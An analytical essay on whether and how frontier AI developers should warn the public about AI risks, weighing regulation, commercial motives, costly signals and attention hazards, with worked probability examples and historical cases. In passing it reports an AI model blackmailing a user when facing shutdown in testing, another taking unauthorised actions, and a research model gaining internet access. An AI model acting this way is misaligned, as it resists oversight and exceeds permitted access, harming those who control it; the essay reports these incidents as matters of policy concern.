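Amodei believes the evidence arrived with Mythos and its hacking abilities. He now wants rules modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft safety. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by the end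 of November 2026 Amodei was also proposing a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

This history weakens the case for spending heavily on early warnings. Amodei says companies like his struggled for years to persuade policymakers with arguments, and that a working model then persuaded them. But Anthropic helped pass most of the transparency laws before Mythos appeared. Early effort seems to have worked better for measures that help governments detect and respond to danger than it would have for detailed restrictions.

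A developer can also prepare to explain evidence of a risk when it appears. *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, advises developers to turn the first clear sign of a risk into a simple, rigorous demonstration for people without technical training. This takes less work than years of general warnings, but it depends on the sign appearing before the harm does.

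Delaying the warning could also make regulation harder. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues that while the public isn't paying attention, AI companies have a reason to make themselves hard to regulate later. They can do this by becoming too important to the economy to restrain, or by tying themselves closely to the armed forces. Fox compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when Citigroup employee Richard Bowen spent more than a year warning the bank about risky mortgages. His superiors did not act, so the example supports early warning only if someone with the power to act is listening.

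### A company that wants restraint needs rules for everyone

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

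The argument is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Rules that bind all of them would remove that disadvantage, but only governments can make such rules, and they won't unless they understand the danger. A company that sincerely wants restraint should therefore spend money explaining the danger to governments.

Events in 2026 both support and weaken the claim that a company can't slow down alone. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow some uses of its models on safety grounds. Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours, OpenAI announced it would supply models for classified networks. But in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cyber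 risks, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

Anthropic then also delayed the first stage of training its next model, pretraining, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That month an outside group had said that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, ABC News, 2026).

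So companies can slow down alone for weeks without dropping out of the race. The argument for binding rules depends only on the weaker claim that none of them could do so for a year or more, and the short pauses of 2026 are consistent with that. But those pauses do show that a company can't use the lack of rules as an excuse for doing nothing.

Even a voluntary agreement may need help from the government. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk breaking competition law. He thinks the technical tools for managing the pace can be built, but that the political will is missing. He doubts it can emerge while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, so he thinks disclosure has to come before the rules.

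### Decisions that affect everyone

If a decision could endanger everybody, the people who bear the risk, or institutions that legitimately represent them, should have a say in it. They can't have a meaningful say without knowing what the developers know. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the July letter, he wrote that democratic decisions are "impossible if the public and policymakers don't have the information". *The Checklist* expressed a similar view two years earlier, in the hope that institutions with democratic legitimacy would make the largest decisions once AI was broadly superhuman.

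Amodei applies the argument to public opinion. He describes public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should" and rejects the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needs better marketing.

However, being concerned about a project is not the same as consenting to it. People who hear a warning but can't stop or change the project have only been notified. Most of the people at risk also live outside the countries where the leading companies operate, so even an American law passed with full information would not have their consent.

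Informed consent also depends on how plainly developers speak. The July letter begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this "outcome is not guaranteed". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was too soft but defended the letter's vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. That may be a good reason for vagueness when building a coalition, but the letter does little for informed consent because it doesn't tell readers how large some of the signatories think the danger is.

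### Would the money and people do more good elsewhere?

A safety researcher who spends a month preparing testimony has a month less to make models safer, and such researchers are scarce. In March 2025, Fox estimated, as a rough upper bound, that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, the research aimed at making AI systems do what people intend. That equalled about 0.3% of the venture capital that AI start-ups raised in 2024. Fox wanted governments to fund much more of this research, partly because funding it would need less public support than regulation would.

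His proposal still requires awareness, because someone must persuade officials to pay. He also notes that if a large research effort failed, policymakers would learn something important about the danger. Warnings can therefore help fund safety research, and the research can inform later warnings.

The direct cost of informing people also seems small. When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in 2026 to tell the world what it was learning about AI's effects, the institute had around 30 people from three existing research groups, according to The Decoder. LinkedIn listed about 5,600 Anthropic employees that July, so the institute's founding staff were roughly 0.5% of that total. One of the three groups stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, and Anthropic would need that work even if it published nothing.

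Lobbying and campaigns compete with safety research more directly, because they produce no knowledge a safety team can use. Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses. Senior leaders' time is probably scarcer than money. Jack Clark, a co-founder, took a new role running the institute. The hours he spends on that, or that a chief executive spends writing policy essays, can't be spent supervising safety work.

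Another objection is that independent people can give the warning better. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, also addressed the UN Security Council in 2026, and he reports that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. Because he has no frontier model to sell, he avoids the suspicion that company executives face. Former employees can also reach a large audience. Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction, and it rose further when company heads called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

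Yet Coxon got his knowledge by working at a developer, and Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, concedes that people inside have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public". Independent voices are better placed to judge the evidence, but someone has to give it to them. A company can help at almost no cost, and without hiring anyone, by releasing its staff from broad confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that such agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns publicly, The Hill reported.

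### Why not stop building it?

Many people find it hard to take a warning seriously when the company giving it keeps building what it warns about. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Bengio tells safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier developers. He argues that the researchers' work isn't slowing the race enough, and that the companies' leaders have spoken often about the risk but done too little about it.

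Developers usually reply that others would build it anyway. They argue that China or a less careful company would take the lead, and the careful company would lose its influence. *The Checklist* adds that safety research depends on access to the most advanced models, and says that staying close to the frontier is perhaps Anthropic's top priority, subject to safety constraints.

This reply assumes that one company's departure would barely slow the technology. OpenAI's quick deal with the Defense Department makes that plausible for a contract, since one existing model can replace another, but it is less plausible for frontier research. If the leading company left, its rivals would lose the competitor that set their pace, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources go into safety when the market is less crowded. However, the company's staff and investors might move to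 its rivals, and nobody knows how many would.

The reply also assumes that the company is safer than whoever would replace it, by enough to outweigh the pressure it puts on everyone else. Bengio writes that each American company claims that it alone would deploy the technology morally, but they can't all be right. He also rejects the argument about China, because he thinks that neither the United States nor China is prepared to build AI safely.

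Finally, "others would build it anyway" can be true if one company stops but false if they all stop together. If every developer continues only because the others do, an agreement or a law could allow them all to stop. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore want rules that would stop everyone, including itself. If it opposed such rules, it would need another reason to continue.

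None of this removes developers' duty to warn. A factory that ought to close should tell its neighbours what it is putting in the river for as long as it operates, but telling them doesn't give it permission to stay open.

### Private briefings and public speech

A developer can call a minister today, while a report or a hearing may take weeks. Speed matters most when publication would cause harm. If a model has found a way into a bank's computers, the bank needs time to fix the flaw before criminals read about it. In private, an executive can also admit doubts or describe a near miss without alarming investors or helping attackers.

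A private warning to officials leaves outsiders with little to check. In July 2026 Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The public heard Altman's summary of the talks but had no record of the evidence he gave or what he asked for. Rivals and researchers can dispute a published claim. METR could challenge Anthropic's reasoning about automated research because Anthropic had published it.

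Private dealings can also lead to private decisions. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that by June 2026, investors and executives were complaining that the US government was deciding case by case who could access frontier models, and were asking for clear rules instead. Companies left out of the discussions could not respond to whatever had persuaded the officials.

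An official who hears from only one company may mistake claims that serve its interests for facts about the technology. Hearing from a second company may not help if the two share an interest. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely for customers, but both have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As Axios notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), companies that keep their models closed stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. The warning may still be correct, but officials would learn more by also hearing from an open-model developer and a scientist with no stake in either kind of model.

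A developer can combine the strengths of the two channels by briefing officials first, publishing as soon as the immediate danger has passed, and saying publicly whom it briefed and what it asked them to do. Regular reporting duties go further because the company no longer chooses when to report. Buck cites California's SB 53, which requires developers to report to the state's emergency office every three months on risks from models they use internally.

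### Developers disclose, others interpret

All five arguments support developers disclosing facts that only they have, such as incidents, test results and the capabilities of unreleased models. The arguments are much weaker support for making developers the main interpreters of those facts. Seeing evidence early doesn't give a company special authority to decide how much risk society should accept, and the argument from consent counts against letting it decide.

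Evaluators, independent scientists and public bodies are better placed than developers to interpret the evidence. According to *The Checklist*, the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address was the need for trusted outside organisations to judge developers' safety claims. These organisations have to avoid conflicts of interest, so a developer can't set one up itself. It can, however, give them access to its models and records, and accept that their findings may embarrass it.

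Facts are hard to separate from interpretation because a company chooses what to measure. In November 2026, Pachocki published a chart of how OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. He suggested that companies use it to help set limits on progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded in December with Anthropic's own curve, noting that companies rarely share such data. He also warned of drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could publish an accurate curve while its models improved in ways the curve did not show.

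Outsiders therefore need a say in what developers disclose. Benton wants companies to reveal how quickly their models are improving and how close those models are to improving themselves, to report near misses as well as incidents, and to let independent assessors check their safety practices against minimum standards. Developers could still argue for particular laws, as Amodei does, but lawmakers could compare those arguments with evidence the company had not selected.

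## Why believe a company that warns about its own product?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". By September, Altman was giving similar warnings at the United Nations, and the Associated Press was asking what both companies had to gain.

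### What a company can gain from a warning

A company that says its model can find security flaws most experts miss is also describing a product that banks and armies would like to buy. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, argues that the more threatening the problem an AI company describes, the sooner it can sell a solution. Her examples are Mythos and an earlier disclosure that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a user during testing when faced with shutdown. The argument fits Mythos better, because anyone who defends a network would pay for hacking skill, whereas few customers want an assistant that might blackmail them.

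Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt competitors. If a compulsory audit cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% from one with sales of $50 million. When Amodei published his proposals for model testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. His proposals cover only models above a threshold of computing power, which spares the smallest firms but not a mid-sized challenger trying to reach the frontier.

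Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, believes that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would make every company do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would bear most of the new costs. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, use its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

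A company can also benefit from rules that are too weak. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A risk of losing control of a model would be hard to prove "imminent", because the model might give little sign of danger until it was too late to stop it.

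Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill shows what its backers are asking for. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

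Safety advocates complained that the draft was too light, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to crush small rivals with heavy rules. It better supports the view that a company may warn sincerely and still prefer a law that suits it. Lawmakers can therefore accept a developer's account of the danger without accepting the remedy it prefers.

The third possible gain is a better price for the company's shares. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing. On 5 June it published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, according to a timeline by The Next Web. A research centre at Fudan University in China also remarked on how close the filing and the paper were, in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued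 the company at $1.5 trillion, a record for a first listing, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an analysis published by ABC News, the Associated Press suggested two motives for the September warnings: the companies had political goals before the November midterm elections, and they and their investors stood to make money from share listings. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That is a fair answer on timing, since Jack Clark warned the Security Council in 2023, long before any listing. But it does not show that the company would have warned as loudly in 2026 if warnings had been bad for business. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed instead to the company's pause in training its most advanced models.

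Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in warfare. That could be true even if every warning were accurate. But existential risk and existing harms overlap more than she suggests, because Amodei based much of his September warning on hacking incidents that had already happened.

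### "Not a safe AI company"

In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It says that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The same nonprofit had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Anthropic's president signed.

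The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, set out its case against Anthropic in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, summarises the case as three charges: Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but presents this ability to investors as a core advantage; it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026; and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

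More than 1,000 people signed the statement, including safety researchers, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to share a single bias. But the statement is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's warnings are correct, because the signatories agreed on a verdict about one company, and the accelerationists and safety researchers among them disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some signatories also have their own interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company. If an interest were enough to dismiss a claim, readers would have to dismiss these signatories' claims too.

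Nate Soares, one of the signatories, thinks that Anthropic warns too softly. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026), he describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". This fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic exaggerates to impress people. A company selling shares has reason to make its technology sound powerful, but also to make the danger sound manageable.

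In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

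Amodei's story confirms that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire, which is part of what the signatories allege. It also describes how that reputation could do some good, if the safety practices are real and recruits can tell that they are. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A locksmith who says your lock is faulty may hope to sell you a new one. If he says it about every lock he sees, you learn very little from his opinion. Economists call such a message cheap talk because sending it requires no sacrifice, so an insincere sender could send it too. A costly signal is an act that is credible because an insincere sender would not gain from it.

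Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 possible technologies are seriously dangerous, so you start with a 10% estimate that any one of them is. A careful company warns about 90 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Half of its 180 warnings are correct, so a warning should raise your estimate from 10% to 50%.

Another company also warns about 90 of the dangerous technologies, but it likes the publicity and warns about 630 of the safe ones too. Only 90 of its 720 warnings are correct, so a warning from it should raise your estimate only to 12.5%. If a company does something expensive, such as halting a profitable project, in 60 of the dangerous cases and 45 of the safe ones, that action should raise your estimate to 57%. This is true even though the company fails to act in the other 40 dangerous cases.

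| What the company does | How often if the danger is serious | How often if it is not | Your estimate if the company does it | Your estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns selectively | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Warns freely | 90% | 70% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Takes a costly step | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |

The costly step is convincing because companies that see no danger rarely take it, not simply because it is expensive. A large reward for looking careful can lead more of them to take it. Anthropic's share sale raised about $81 billion, so if a reputation for caution had lifted the price by 1%, the company would have collected about $800 million more. For that sum, a company that saw no danger might also accept a few weeks' delay. If such companies took the step in 30% of safe cases instead of 5%, seeing it would raise your estimate only to 18%.

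Hard evidence avoids part of this problem. A company cannot fake a working attack on software, because the software's maintainers can test it. Ding models a lab that has such evidence and can publish it or stay silent. Publishing helps defenders, but it also hints that the lab is ahead, which may prompt a rival to speed up. The labs with the most valuable leads lose the most from that, so they stay silent more often.

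Suppose a lab gains 4 from publishing a warning, but its rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Each time that happens, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced lab loses 2. On average, publishing is therefore worth 2 to the advanced lab and 3 to the less advanced one, and each will publish only if checking and preparing the evidence costs less than that. If those costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, advanced labs publish 20% of their dangerous findings and less advanced labs publish 30%. Outsiders who worry only about exaggerated warnings can therefore overlook the true warnings that labs withhold.

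Ding also shows why the motive for publishing matters even when the evidence is sound. If a lab benefits from publishing only through a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to make a sacrifice to publish implies that the warning reduces the risk overall. Outside rewards remove this guarantee, because the lab might then publish even when the harm from the rival's reaction outweighs the good the defenders do. Ding's example is a subsidy for reporting, but a higher share price could have the same effect.

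### Two labs with private alarms

A rival lab has particular reason to doubt a warning, because a false alarm could slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes two competing labs. Each has a private early-warning system, such as a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

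The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. The labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for taking action. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action.

A simple example, with payoffs invented for illustration, shows how such a trap can work. A safety project costs a lab 2 and removes the danger from its own model. A lab that does the project while its rival does not also falls behind, which costs it another 6. A disaster from either model costs each lab 40. If both labs' warning systems put the risk from each model at 15%, the expected cost of each model's danger is 6 per lab, and the payoffs are:

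- Both do the project: −2 each.
- Neither does it: −12 each.
- Only one does it: −14 for that lab and −6 for its rival.

Both labs would be far better off doing the project together. But a lab that expects its rival to keep racing loses 14 by doing the project and 12 by waiting, so it waits. It would act alone only if the risk were above 20%, where the expected harm it prevents exceeds the total cost of 8. Once both labs were doing the project, neither would want to stop unless the risk fell below 5%. Between 5% and 20%, labs continue whichever course they began with, so two racing labs would keep racing even if both believed a warning that the risk was 15%.

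A lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine a rival lab's trust in everything it shares. Suppose a test raises an alarm for half of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the rival initially sees a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and knows that the lab ran one test, an alarm should raise its estimate to 36%. But a lab that runs ten such tests on a safe model has a 65% chance of at least one alarm. If the rival suspects that the lab ran ten independent tests and showed it only one that raised an alarm, its estimate should rise only to about 15%. The lab could avoid this by publishing its list of tests before running them.

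The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence, because a lab that exaggerates to a close competitor can expect to be found out soon. Early warnings are therefore less credible, since the lab furthest ahead sees a danger first and no rival is close enough to confirm it. The paper also considers whether labs could manipulate current early-warning systems to their advantage, and offers a simple way to score warnings. The scoring draws on a published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, about AI models that scheme against their developers.

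### Which acts have cost the companies something?

Embedded evaluators could stand in for that nearby rival. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

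The main drawback for the companies is losing some control over bad news. A company that had exaggerated its caution would have more to fear from such reports than a careful one, so the arrangement has the structure of a costly signal. Anthropic's offer to METR is more informative than ordinary testing by a contractor because Anthropic has no veto. OpenAI's right to request delays matters more if the evaluators find an urgent problem, because a report that arrives after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

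Karpf had doubted the idea a month before Anthropic published its terms. He pointed out that bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's engineers earn, he thought many would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. If the company's own funders paid them well, they would hardly be independent. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

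METR's earlier criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings. Yet Gyges's point still holds as long as access is voluntary. Outsiders will learn more about the arrangement once METR has published something that hurts Anthropic commercially and still has its desks. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry, though this is weaker than requiring them.

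OpenAI lost computing time and part of its schedule to its pauses. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access. That restriction still places some burden on the company after the pause.

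The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the August one covered only some of the work. The September pause also followed a specific containment failure, which even a company with no concern for humanity's future would probably stop to fix, if only to avoid lawsuits and lost customers. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI had a real containment problem, but weaker evidence of how much it would give up for safety. The same applies to Anthropic, which paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Still, these incidents count against the idea that the companies made up the danger to attract attention.

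Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments counts against its credibility. The commitments were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is valuable because it binds a company before it knows how much it would lose by pausing. Because Anthropic has withdrawn one such promise, outsiders have reason to give less weight to any similar promise it makes later.

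The usual argument against stopping alone is that a less careful company would take the lead, and the same argument supports withdrawing the promise. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise. Amodei now writes that the company would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for this, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the condition had been met.

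### What outsiders can check

A claim can be true even if the speaker benefits from it, so attacks on the motives of people who warn about AI don't refute the warnings. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In the worked example, even a warning from the company that warned freely raised the estimated chance of danger slightly, from 10% to 12.5%. A warning would be a reason to think AI safer only if companies warned more often when there was no danger than when there was. If a developer's motives make its warnings uninformative, people should keep their earlier estimate and look for other evidence.

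Some of that evidence is easy to obtain. Software maintainers can check whether a flaw that a model found is real and how serious it is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, already evaluates some companies' models and could compare its results with theirs. Investors and reporters can compare what a company tells the stock market about self-improving AI with what it tells the United Nations. American law makes a company liable for misleading investors in a share prospectus, so a false claim of danger carries more legal risk there than in a speech.

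Policy requests also leave a written record. Anyone can compare a bill that a developer circulates with its chief executive's speeches about the danger, as Hashim and Mowshowitz did in October. Lawmakers could ask every developer to publish its draft bills and proposed amendments, which would make such comparisons possible without a leak.

Claims about what happens inside a company are harder to check. Evaluators could publish how many redactions a company demanded and how long any delay lasted, even when they cannot reveal what it removed. They could also confirm that a pause took place and which training runs it covered. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if both agreed, it might be able to assure each company that the other's warnings rest on sound evidence without sharing technical secrets.

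## Can warnings start or speed up a race?

A rival can fully believe a developer's warning and speed up because of it. A machine that could overpower humanity would also be a formidable weapon, and in the payoff model, a warning that raised the value of winning in this way brought the prisoner's dilemma back. Amodei describes the level of AI that worries him as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means it as a reason for care, but a government might reasonably want one for its economic value.

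*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways in which true information can cause harm. Some data are dangerous in themselves, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb, can also be dangerous if a reader has the skill to develop it. An attention hazard arises when someone increases a risk merely by drawing attention to an especially potent idea or fact, even if it is already public.

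Someone who wants to harm a country has many possible methods and doesn't know which would work best. When the country's experts publicly debate its worst vulnerability, they help him choose, and better analysis helps him more. Bostrom adds that a demonstration can prompt others to start work simply by proving that something is possible. He does not estimate how often such harms occur or whether they outweigh the benefits of openness. Three well-documented cases give some idea. In two of them, the people who heard the warning were not enemies, but hurried because it frightened them.

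### The Einstein-Szilard letter

In the summer of 1939, Germany stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized. Stoff's *The "Einstein Letter"* recounts that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought this could only mean Germany was building an atomic bomb. Szilard and two colleagues persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt.

Einstein told Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction now seemed almost certain to be achievable, and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". He ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium. In the full text, available in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, he also asked for someone to keep the government informed, secure a supply of uranium and speed up the experiments. He did not suggest that anybody hold back, so Roosevelt acted in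 line with the letter when he moved faster.

Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, read the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October and stressed the danger of this research in German hands. By November a new advisory committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments, according to the Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020). The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, followed in 1942.

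The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others. By early 1941 his committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon, and it had failed to persuade the government's scientific administrators to try. The real push came from Britain, whose committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. The British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, listened and took over the work in late 1941.

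If Wellerstein is right, news that a bomb was within reach did more to speed up the programme than news that Germany might want one. By the same reasoning, evidence that a dangerous AI capability is close would be more likely to start a sprint than a general warning that AI is dangerous. Wellerstein attributes the letter's fame to the government, which slipped copies into early printings of its official account of the project after the war because the approval of a well-known pacifist helped to justify the bomb.

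Keeping quiet would probably have achieved little. *Death dust, 1941* (Wellerstein, 2014) points out that the idea of nuclear weapons was not secret before Hiroshima. The physicist Ernest Lawrence believed that if the Germans had hidden their discovery of fission, Americans would have discovered it themselves within weeks.

But the warning was wrong about how far Germany had got, since its uranium project never came close to a bomb. Einstein later said he would never have lifted a finger had he known "that the Germans would not succeed", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. His physics was sound, but he had little evidence of Germany's progress besides a trade restriction and some family connections in Berlin.

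### Zawahiri's memo

In a message dated 15 April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that despite the extreme danger of biological weapons, al-Qaeda had taken no notice of them until "the enemy drew our attention to them" by voicing concern again and again about how simple they were to make. The next month, he and al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, started a weapons programme. The message was on a pair of computers that a journalist bought in Kabul after the fall of the Taliban in 2001, and that had reportedly come from Atif's office.

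This is an unusually clear statement of an attention hazard, because the listener himself names the warning as the cause. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* suggests he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar on television to illustrate an anthrax attack on Washington. A photograph of him doing so allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

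The warnings play a smaller part in other accounts. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee for such weapons. Harmouch (2026) describes the ambition as longstanding and notes that bin Laden called acquiring these weapons a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* gives frustration with the lack of progress in al-Qaeda's nuclear effort as another possible motive.

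So al-Qaeda would very likely have wanted to kill on a large scale even without Cohen's warning. The warnings may have changed which weapon it tried and when. That fits Bostrom's account, in which attention shortens a search by someone who already has a motive.

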